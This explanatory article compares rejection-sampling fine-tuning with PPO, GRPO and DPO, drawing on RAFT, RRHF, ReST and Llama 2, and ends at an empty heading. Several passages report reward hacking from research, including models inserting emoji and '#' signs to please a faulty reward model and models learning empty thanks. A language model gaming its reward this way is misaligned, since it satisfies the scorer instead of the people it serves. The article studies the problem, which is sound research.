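# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in published chatbot training recipes, and how it compares with PPO and DPO

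## Four ways to train on scored answers

Pretraining on web pages, books and code teaches a large language model to continue a passage of text. At that stage it may well follow a question with more questions, because its training data includes lists of questions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which shows it what good answers look like. People can write such answers by hand, but that is slow and expensive, and judging an answer is easier than writing one. So developers have the model produce several answers to a prompt, collect judgments of which are better, and train it on those judgments. These methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some of them involve no reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

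Four methods recur in the published recipes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the best of several answers and trains the model to imitate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a lighter variant of PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert calls rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique. He also writes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over the simpler alternatives, though he says the benefit is hard to quantify.

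### Demonstrations and the reward model

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three training steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, then trained a separate model to predict human preferences, and finally used that model's scores to train the first model further with PPO.

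The imitation step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. Write π for the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a source of answers; π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability it gives to token number t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss that training drives down is

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

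where Σₜ adds up over the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model finds every token of the given answer likely. Nothing in it depends on who wrote the answer, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes advantage of that.

For the preference step, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36). On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number r(x, y). With y⁺ for the preferred answer of a pair and y⁻ for the other,

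reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The human judgments are noisy, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

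To see how the methods use scores differently, suppose a policy has produced four answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 2.0 (A), 1.0 (B), 0.5 (C) and −1.0 (D). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would prefer A to B about 73% of the time and A to D about 95% of the time.

### Keeping the best answer

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws n answers y₁ … yₙ from the policy (here the subscript numbers whole answers), scores them, and picks

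ŷ = the yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ)

It then minimises the ordinary SFT loss on the prompt paired with ŷ. With n = 4, the model trains only on A, so B, a decent answer, is discarded along with D. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed repeating the procedure in rounds as a replacement for PPO.

Some developers instead set a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.8, A and B both pass and get equal weight in training, even though A scored a full point higher. The minimum also changes which prompts are used in training, since a prompt with no passing answer drops out and an easy one may supply several. Lambert's textbook describes a related variant that takes the top answers across a whole batch. In its example of five prompts with four answers each, the five best answers include two for one prompt and none for another. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the result,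 called a verifier, can replace the learned score, and the filter then keeps the correct answers.

The textbook gives the usual range as 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt, at a sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0. As a control, it proposes fine-tuning a second model on answers picked at random from the same samples. If the reward-selected run does no better than this control, the reward model or the samples are giving no useful signal.

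*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) lists the weaknesses of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model makes many updates on one fixed batch of samples. It gets no direct signal from discarded answers, so a recurring mistake can survive. Sampling ten answers for each of 100,000 prompts takes a million generations but yields only 100,000 training examples. Patel regards over-optimization as the most serious problem. If the scorer rates long answers slightly too high, repeatedly training on the top-scoring answers will make the model long-winded. In the extreme, the model drifts into bad writing that still scores well. This is called reward hacking, and it can affect every method that trains against a learned score.

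### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The standard measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy q and an old policy p, it is the average of log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) over answers y drawn from q, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Developers want it small because a policy close to the old one probably keeps its abilities, and because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

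Best-of-n, the procedure of sampling n answers and returning the top one, has a simple limit:

KL(best-of-n ‖ policy) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. At n = 8 this comes to 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2; at n = 30 it is still only 2.4. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can do no more than return the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit. The formula comes close to the truth when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. That should hold for long chat answers and fail for one-word ones.

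If the policy could produce only the four answers A, B, C and D, each a quarter of the time, best-of-4 would return A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%. The divergence from the original policy is then 0.59, below the bound of 0.64. Beirami and colleagues also show that, as scored by the reward model, best-of-n can beat a single sample from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% at n = 8. These figures describe the sampling procedure, which a model fine-tuned on the winners only approximates. Each further round also starts from a policy that has already moved away from the original.

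### PPO and GRPO

PPO puts the limit on movement into the objective itself. It seeks the policy π with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over answers y drawn from π. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to produce answer A, then at β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off A's score of 2.0.

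This objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). If the four answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the best policy gives A 61%, B 22%, C 14% and D 3%. These probabilities are fairly close to those from best-of-4, and a smaller β would concentrate the policy further on A. A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, so PPO approaches the solution by trial and error.

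At each step the current policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value model or critic, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from that point on. The difference between the reward received and the critic's estimate is the advantage, Aₜ. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, by maximising

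min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

in which ρₜ is the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the sample. The clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a well-rewarded token has become 20% likelier, pushing it further on the same sample gains nothing. Then the loop starts again with new answers.

The critic is a nuisance in practice. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make an estimate at every token although the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to do without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline:

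Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)

where rᵢ is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and every token of an answer shares that answer's advantage. The four scores average 0.625, so A gets a weight of +1.375, B +0.375, C −0.125 and D −1.625. C has a positive score and still loses probability, because it is below average for its group. *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group. Taking that as 1.25 (the sample formula), the weights become +1.1, +0.3, −0.1 and −1.3. Patel's version leaves the division out, following a later correction of the method. The update is otherwise PPO's clipped one, and in *DeepSeekMath* the KL penalty moves from the reward into the loss.

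### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO and gets rid of the loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the ideal solution above and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer then equals β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the reward-model loss one score is subtracted from another, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains contains nothing but the two policies:

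DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

As before, y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π₀ is the frozen reference. Training needs a file of preference pairs but no sampling. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

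In the original version of DPO, people choose the better answer in each pair. A developer who already has a reward model can build the pairs from its scores instead, commonly by taking the top and bottom answers, here A and D. The loss does not use the 3.0-point gap between their scores. A and B, which are one point apart, would start with the same loss (log 2, about 0.69) and the same weight in the update. Training also continues to push A and D apart after the policy's own margin corresponds to 3.0 points, because the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Since the loss depends only on this margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided D's likelihood falls faster than A's.

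### Where the methods part

*DeepSeekMath* compares these methods by writing each one as the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by a weight for each answer. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how the weight is set. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for the rest.

| Method | Use of A, B, C and D | Pushes bad answers down? | Source of samples | Models in memory during updates | Does score size matter? |
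|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning | A only | No | Policy at the start of the round | 1 | No, only rank |
| Filter at 0.8 | A and B equally | No | Policy at the start of the round | 1 | Only relative to the bar |
| PPO | Each one against the critic's estimate | Yes | Current policy | 4 | Yes |
| GRPO | +1.375, +0.375, −0.125, −1.625 | Yes | Current policy | 3 | Yes |
| DPO | A up relative to D | Yes, one per pair | Fixed file of pairs | 2 | No |

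Fine-tuning on A lowers the probability of D a little, since probabilities must add up to one, but it does so regardless of how bad D was. Whether this does any harm is disputed. Another open dispute concerns fresh samples, meaning answers from the current version of the policy. The table shows the usual practice, but developers can also resample for rejection sampling after every few updates, or run DPO in rounds with new pairs each time. Comparing PPO with DPO on a fixed file therefore changes both the algorithm and the freshness of the data, and either could explain a difference in the result.

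The simpler methods appeal to groups with few GPUs largely because they need less memory. PPO typically holds the policy, reference, critic and reward models in memory at once, whereas Dong and colleagues could generate, score and fine-tune in separate stages with one model loaded at a time. Their method needs more sampling, however, because it discards most of the responses the policy generates.

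If a reward model multiplied all its scores by ten, best-of-4 would still pick A, and DPO would still get the pair of A and D. The mean-baseline weights would grow tenfold, or stay the same if the method divides by the standard deviation. Dong and colleagues consider insensitivity to scale an advantage and conjecture that ranking also withstands noise in the scores better. The argument for using score sizes is that a gap of 3.0 holds information that a gap of 0.1 does not. NVIDIA later built a variant of DPO, reward-aware preference optimization, to use that information.

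### What the benchmarks measure

Four tests recur in the evidence. MT-Bench asks a chatbot 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts taken from real users' conversations. IFEval gives about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A model can raise its scores on the first three tests by writing in a style the judge is biased toward. IFEval avoids this problem but covers only explicit constraints.

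### Before 2023

The statistical idea of rejection sampling goes back to John von Neumann in 1951. Chatbot researchers first used reward models only to select answers, and later began fine-tuning on the selected answers. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with a web browser. They then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. They called this rejection sampling, although it did not change the model's weights. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of a version trained with PPO against the same reward model 58% of the time, and adding PPO to best-of-n brought no significant benefit. The comparison was uneven because best-of-64 uses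 64 times the computation for each answer, and Nakano and colleagues note that repeated attempts also let the model visit more websites and choose with hindsight.

OpenAI soon moved the selection into training, with people scoring the answers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's index of its models, which lists text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned on human demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This procedure, which OpenAI called FeedME, filters the model's samples and keeps only those with the top score. For the next model, text-davinci-003, OpenAI switched to PPO against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* presented text-davinci-003, unlike text-davinci-002, as a true RLHF model.

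## RAFT: fine-tuning on the best-scored answer in place of PPO

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI switched to PPO, Dong and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Illinois argued for the opposite change, from PPO to fine-tuning on the best-scored answers. They called their method RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning.

The RAFT paper argues that ordinary SFT is limited because a fixed set of good answers would have to cover everything the best policy might write, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. PPO avoids this problem by having the model generate new answers, but it learns by trial and error and is often unstable. RAFT also generates new answers but trains on the best-scored ones with supervised learning, which is more stable and has fewer settings. Besides the usual SFT settings, a developer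 chooses the number of prompts per round, the number of answers per prompt (K, the n of best-of-n), the sampling temperature and, optionally, a KL coefficient.

Loading one model at a time also leaves memory for a better reward model. On a machine with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so they used a 3-billion-parameter one that ordered about 75% of validation pairs correctly. RAFT could have used their 13-billion-parameter one, which ordered about 82% correctly. RAFT's training data is also a file of finished answers, so people can check it for reward hacking before the model trains on it.

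### The loop

Each round of RAFT applies best-of-K fine-tuning to a new batch of prompts. In the chatbot experiments, a batch held 2,048 prompts, and the model trained for two passes on the best-scored answer to each. The rounds continue until the reward levels off. With K = 32, the model writes 65,536 answers per round and trains on 3% of them.

Dong and colleagues rank answers within each prompt because the reward model was trained only on comparisons of answers to the same prompt. If the answers to one prompt score between 4 and 6 and the answers to another score between −1 and 1, ranking them all together would put the worst answer to the first prompt ahead of the best answer to the second, though the gap might not reflect a difference in quality. Where scores are comparable across prompts, ranking the whole batch together needs fewer samples.

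The optional KL term subtracts PPO's penalty from each score before RAFT ranks the answers. The penalty is β times the log ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. In the first round the two probabilities are identical, so the penalty is zero for every answer. Later, it lowers the scores of answers that training has made much more likely. In the earlier example, A scored 2.0 and B scored 1.0, so at β = 0.1, B overtakes A only if A's log ratio exceeds B's by more than 10. The penalty constrains training less than it does in PPO because it can only change which answer is chosen, and nothing in the SFT loss limits how far training on that answer moves the model.

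### Why rounds rather than a larger K

A larger K gives better winners, with quickly diminishing returns. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, then

average reward of best-of-K ≤ average reward of one sample + B √( (log K)/2 )

This guarantee is uninformative for the values of K in the experiments, since at K = 8 the added term is already 1.02B, more than the whole range of the reward. The slow growth of √(log K) matters more, and it also appears in more realistic cases. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 8 samples is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 32 is 2.1 above it, so taking four times as many samples raises the best reward by only about two thirds of a standard deviation. A new round, by contrast, starts from a model whose average reward has already risen.

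K also had a modest effect. At temperature 0.85, the final reward was 2.180 for K = 8, 2.251 for K = 16 and 2.329 for K = 32.

Even after 10 to 12 rounds of RAFT, the model's average reward was lower than that of the best-of-32 answers sampled before training. Those answers, sampled at temperature 1.0, averaged 3.43. Training on such answers raised the model's average from 0.772 to 2.294, a little over half the distance. The comparison is rough, because the 3.43 probably comes from training prompts and the other two figures come from held-out ones, but training on the best answers clearly gave the model only part of the gain from selecting them.

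### The LLaMA-7B experiment

The main test used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained it further with either RAFT or PPO against the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. They tested on 4,608 held-out prompts. As well as reward, they measured perplexity on preferred answers held out from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, and it rises when training makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

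| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 128 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | about 2.16 | 4.469 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 150 |

The headline comparison is between RAFT with K = 32, which reached a reward of 2.294, and the more heavily penalized PPO run, which reached 2.077. With the lighter penalty, PPO reached about 2.16, slightly above RAFT with K = 8 at the same temperature. Lowering RAFT's temperature to 0.7 raised its K = 8 reward to 2.198, barely above PPO's. RAFT's advantage at K = 8 is therefore in perplexity, while at K = 32 it leads on both reward and perplexity.

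GPT-4 and seven human evaluators also compared answers to 100 prompts. Against the heavily penalized PPO run, people preferred RAFT with K = 32 in 66 cases and PPO in 14. Against the lightly penalized run, they preferred RAFT in 44 cases and PPO in 32, with 24 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. GPT-4 favored RAFT by 69 to 28 in this second comparison, but RAFT's answers were about 25% longer than the PPO model's, which may explain part of the margin.

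RAFT took 5, 6 and 7 hours to converge with K = 8, 16 and 32, while the fastest PPO setting took 8.7. Time rose more slowly than K because runs with a larger K needed fewer rounds, 10 to 12 compared with 15 to 18 at K = 8.

Temperature mattered less than K. At K = 8, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 made the answers more varied and lowered the final reward only from 2.198 to 2.143. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest using the highest temperature that still gives sensible text and making up the lost reward with a larger K. RAFT benefited little from the KL penalty, which PPO usually needs to stay fluent. A coefficient of 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but cut the reward to 2.029 and barely changed perplexity.

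Because sampling and training are separate, the answers can also come from another model. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is smaller and weaker than LLaMA-7B, started at a reward of −1.23. Training on its own best answers raised the reward to 0.210, while training on LLaMA-7B's best answers raised it to 0.739. A developer with models of several sizes could sample from the largest and train them all on the same answers.

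### How strong was the PPO baseline?

These results are from 2023 and cover one small model, which the two methods trained differently. RAFT updated all the weights. Doing the same with PPO took too much memory, so Dong and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

Using LoRA did not necessarily limit PPO's performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reported experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even when the added matrices were tiny, but only with the right settings. The best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and adapters on the attention layers alone, a common choice at the time, did worse. Dong and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and chose the higher, so the best one may well have been higher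 still. Their PPO run fairly represents what a group with eight mid-range GPUs could get from a standard library in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of how well PPO can perform.

The RAFT paper concedes that PPO may be better when a developer wants only a slight change to the model. RAFT changed the model substantially in its first rounds, and its trade-off between reward and perplexity was better than PPO's only once the reward had passed about 1.85.

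An independent test from the same year favored PPO. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained LLaMA-7B with several methods and had people compare the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003. The SFT model won 44.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, which they call expert iteration, raised that to 45.7%, within the margin of error, while PPO reached 55.1%. The SFT model also reached 50.7% without further training when it wrote 1,024 answers to each prompt and the reward model chose one. So the reward model was picking better answers, but fine-tuning on those answers did not reproduce most of the gain.

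The result has two weaknesses. PPO more than doubled the length of answers, and the annotators liked long answers. Dubois and colleagues also describe a single round of sampling and fine-tuning, whereas RAFT relies on many. But more rounds do not always close the gap. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small mathematics models trained with three rounds of expert iteration still did worse than those trained with PPO.

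The 2023 experiments support RAFT as a stable method that needs few computing resources and can match a modestly tuned PPO. They do not show that RAFT makes better use of a reward model than PPO does when PPO has enough memory and tuning.

### Noise and reward hacking

Two of RAFT's claimed advantages concern faults in the reward model. To test the first, resistance to noise, Dong and colleagues added random errors to the scores. PPO converged more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 changed little. An error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change RAFT's ranking, and an error in one answer's score usually means training on the second- or third-best of 32. But they ran this test without subtracting a fixed baseline from the rewards, which they otherwise did because it steadies PPO, and this probably made PPO look more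 fragile than it would have with the baseline.

The second advantage is that researchers can inspect the data before training on it. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model wrongly gave high scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began inserting both at random. The researchers noticed because the variety of the selected answers fell sharply. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers and continued. PPO updates the model on samples as it produces them, so there is no natural point at which to inspect and clean them.

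Inspection catches only faults that a reader or a simple statistic can detect. When members of the group presented RAFT on the forum LessWrong, in *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, a reader objected that the method seemed no less vulnerable to inputs on which the reward model is badly wrong. Dong and colleagues' own experiments support this objection. They trained against two weak reward models and used the score from their 3-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for true quality. Under both RAFT and PPO, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the weak model's score held steady or kept climbing. With the weaker of the two, built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then lost much of its improvement. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping training when the reward begins to flatten.

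The main reward figures share this limitation because they come from the same reward model that trained the policies. They measure how well each method raised that model's score. The only evidence of whether people liked the result is the votes on 100 prompts.

### RRHF: using the losing answers

At almost the same time, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed another replacement for PPO, which keeps the losing answers. The researchers, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, collected six answers per prompt, four from the model and two from the dataset. For each answer they computed p, the average log-probability per token under the current model. To the SFT loss on the best answer they added

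ranking loss = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs in which answer i has the lower reward

RRHF's ranking loss is zero once the model assigns higher probabilities to better answers than to worse ones. With answers A to D from the earlier example, RAFT would train on A alone, while RRHF would also push the probability of B above that of C, and C above D. Neither method uses the size of the gaps between scores.

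Yuan and colleagues then removed the ranking loss, which leaves something close to a single round of RAFT. Their starting model, Alpaca-7B, had a reward of −1.18. Training it only to imitate the best answer raised the reward to −1.14, and adding the ranking loss raised it to −1.03, the same as PPO. Three runs of a near-identical setup differed by only 0.04, so the effect of the ranking loss is probably real. Most of the gain in this experiment came from the comparisons between answers, which RAFT discards. Dong and Xiong themselves later trained on both the best and the worst answer.

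The full RRHF model's average reward was −1.02, close to the −0.95 average for the best answers in its training data, and Yuan and colleagues call the method a best-of-n learner. RRHF had an easier target than RAFT, since the best of six answers is much less exceptional than the best of 32. In human votes, RRHF did about as well as PPO, with 27 wins, 25 losses and 48 ties.

When Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF on new answers drawn from the current model every 32 training steps, the reward rose to 0.34, but perplexity rose from about 14 to 64 because the model had learned to write friendly, empty strings of thanks. Adding a KL penalty restored sensible text at a reward of −0.86, still better than PPO's. RAFT refreshed its samples just as often, every 2,048 prompts, and stayed fluent without a penalty, so refreshing the samples can't fully explain RRHF's problem. RRHF's ranking loss and its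 less accurate reward model, which ordered 68% of pairs correctly, may also have contributed.

### ReST: using the samples more than once

RAFT discards its samples after one round of fine-tuning. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2023) proposed reusing each batch for several rounds. In a Grow step, the model writes a large set of answers, which are added to the original human-written data. Several Improve steps follow, each fine-tuning the model on the answers above a minimum score. The minimum rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later sets are better but smaller, so the learning rate is lowered to prevent overfitting. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as the special case with one Improve step per Grow step and a minimum score set to keep the same fraction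 of samples each time.

ReST was tested on machine translation, where good automatic scorers already existed. On German-to-English translation, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached only 71.6, although it drew 24 million samples, compared with 16 million for ReST's single Grow step. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. The PPO run looks badly tuned, since it barely raised its own reward and damaged the translations, so the comparison probably overstates ReST's advantage. *Beyond Human Data* describes a successor for mathematics and code that went back to one Improve step per round of sampling, as in RAFT.

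Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. Reward-model scores kept rising with further Grow steps, while human scores were highest after one. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed this to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moved away from the data used to train the reward model. They suggested collecting new human judgments on the latest policy's answers and updating the reward model between Grow steps, but did not test this.

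## Llama 2-Chat: successive rounds of rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta was already collecting new human judgments between rounds of training when Gulcehre and colleagues suggested doing so. In July 2023, a month before the ReST paper, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model before sampling again.

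### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Meta started the supervised stage with public instruction data, but much of it lacked the variety and quality needed for a chatbot. The team set aside millions of these examples and paid annotators to write better ones, stopping at 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the resulting model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good. Meta therefore shifted its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

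For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. To get varied answers, Meta drew the two from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons and totaled 1,418,091. Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Llama 2* that this data would cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 per comparison.

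The weekly schedule kept the reward models up to date as the chatbot's answers changed. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from its latest models. It also included answers from the previous version, so it could check at no extra cost whether the new version was better. Over time, annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal because both answers were now good.

### Two reward models

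Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict, which makes them harder for a single model to learn. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful to the person asking, but they are unsafe. Both reward models started as copies of a chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model without some of that knowledge might give high scores to made-up facts.

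Meta also changed the loss so that it took account of how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer:

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

In one version, the margin m is 1 for a significantly better answer, 2/3 for a better one, 1/3 for a slightly better one and 0 for a near tie. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss without a margin is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.69, the same loss as for tied scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This version raised accuracy on significantly better answers from 79.1% to 80.4%, but average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%. Wider gaps between scores affect PPO directly, but they help rejection sampling only if they also improve the ranking.

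The final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons. This is lower than the 75% and 82% of the RAFT reward models, but Meta's pairs were hard, and the same model reached 72.0% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. On Meta's own pairs, its accuracy was 80.7% when one answer was significantly better and 54.7%, close to chance, when the two were nearly equal. Mistakes on nearly equal pairs matter little when choosing the best of K answers, because either answer is about as good. Touvron and colleagues likewise consider accuracy on clearly different answers the most important.

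### Breadth and depth

In each round, Meta sampled K answers to every prompt from its most recent model, scored them with the best reward model it had at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Touvron and colleagues say this differs from PPO in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broader because it samples K answers to each prompt, where PPO samples one. PPO is deeper because each new batch of answers comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch, while rejection sampling draws all its answers from the policy as it stood at the start of the round.

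PPO and rejection sampling differed greatly in depth. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations. In each iteration the model generated 512 answers and learned from them in eight updates of 64 answers each, and the updated model then generated the next 512. Rejection sampling switched to a newer model only when Meta had a new version ready, which happened a handful of times over the whole project. Touvron and colleagues remark that their repeated rounds made the two methods less different. If Meta had made a new version after every few hundred answers, rejection sampling would have had nearly the same depth as PPO, though it would still have learned only from the highest-scoring answers.

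Touvron and colleagues illustrated the benefit of sampling more answers by plotting the highest and median reward among up to 100 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grows, the highest reward keeps rising while the median stays flat. They interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. In the RAFT experiments, one model realized only a little over half of a similar gap, so the gap is better read as an upper limit on the gain.

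Touvron and colleagues do not state which K they used in training, so nobody can reproduce the recipe exactly or work out how much compute its sampling took. Such omissions are common. Lambert's RLHF Book notes that many prominent papers have used rejection sampling, but no canonical implementation or documentation exists.

### Sampling only from the largest model

Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on them too, aiming to pass on some of the large model's abilities, which is known as distillation. This also avoided sampling and scoring separately for each size. The approach resembles the RAFT experiment in which GPT-Neo-2.7B gained more from LLaMA-7B's best answers than from its own. Touvron and colleagues did not run that comparison for Llama 2 and left the effect of distillation to future work.

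During rejection sampling, the smaller models imitated a stronger model's answers instead of learning from their own. Meta ran PPO on models of every size, and each learned from answers it wrote itself. The published results are not enough to tell whether PPO helps a 7-billion-parameter model more or less than the 70-billion-parameter one. It may help the smaller model more because it corrects mistakes that only that model makes, or less because the smaller model's own best answers are worse than those it has already imitated.

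### A higher temperature after training

Best-of-K works only if the K answers differ, and training on preferences makes a model's answers more alike. Touvron and colleagues measured how the highest reward among the sampled answers changed with temperature for the SFT model and a later RLHF model. For the RLHF model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers. They concluded that developers with limited compute need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

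A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.25 changes these to about 85% and 15%. Over hundreds of tokens, small shifts like this produce noticeably different answers, and a higher temperature can restore some of the variety that training removed.

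Dong and colleagues got a slightly higher final reward at lower temperatures. This does not contradict the result from Touvron and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues measured the average reward of the trained model with K = 8, while Touvron and colleagues measured the score of the best answer before training on it. The best of 100 answers can be excellent even if a few of the others are bad.

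The loss of variety also depended on the kind of prompt. Touvron and colleagues took 10 creative and 10 factual prompts and sampled 25 answers to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, later versions' answers still became more varied as the temperature rose, much like the SFT model's. On factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same answer whatever the temperature. This is desirable in a chatbot, but it leaves best-of-K with little to choose from, since the answers may differ only in wording.

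### How V3 got worse at rhyming

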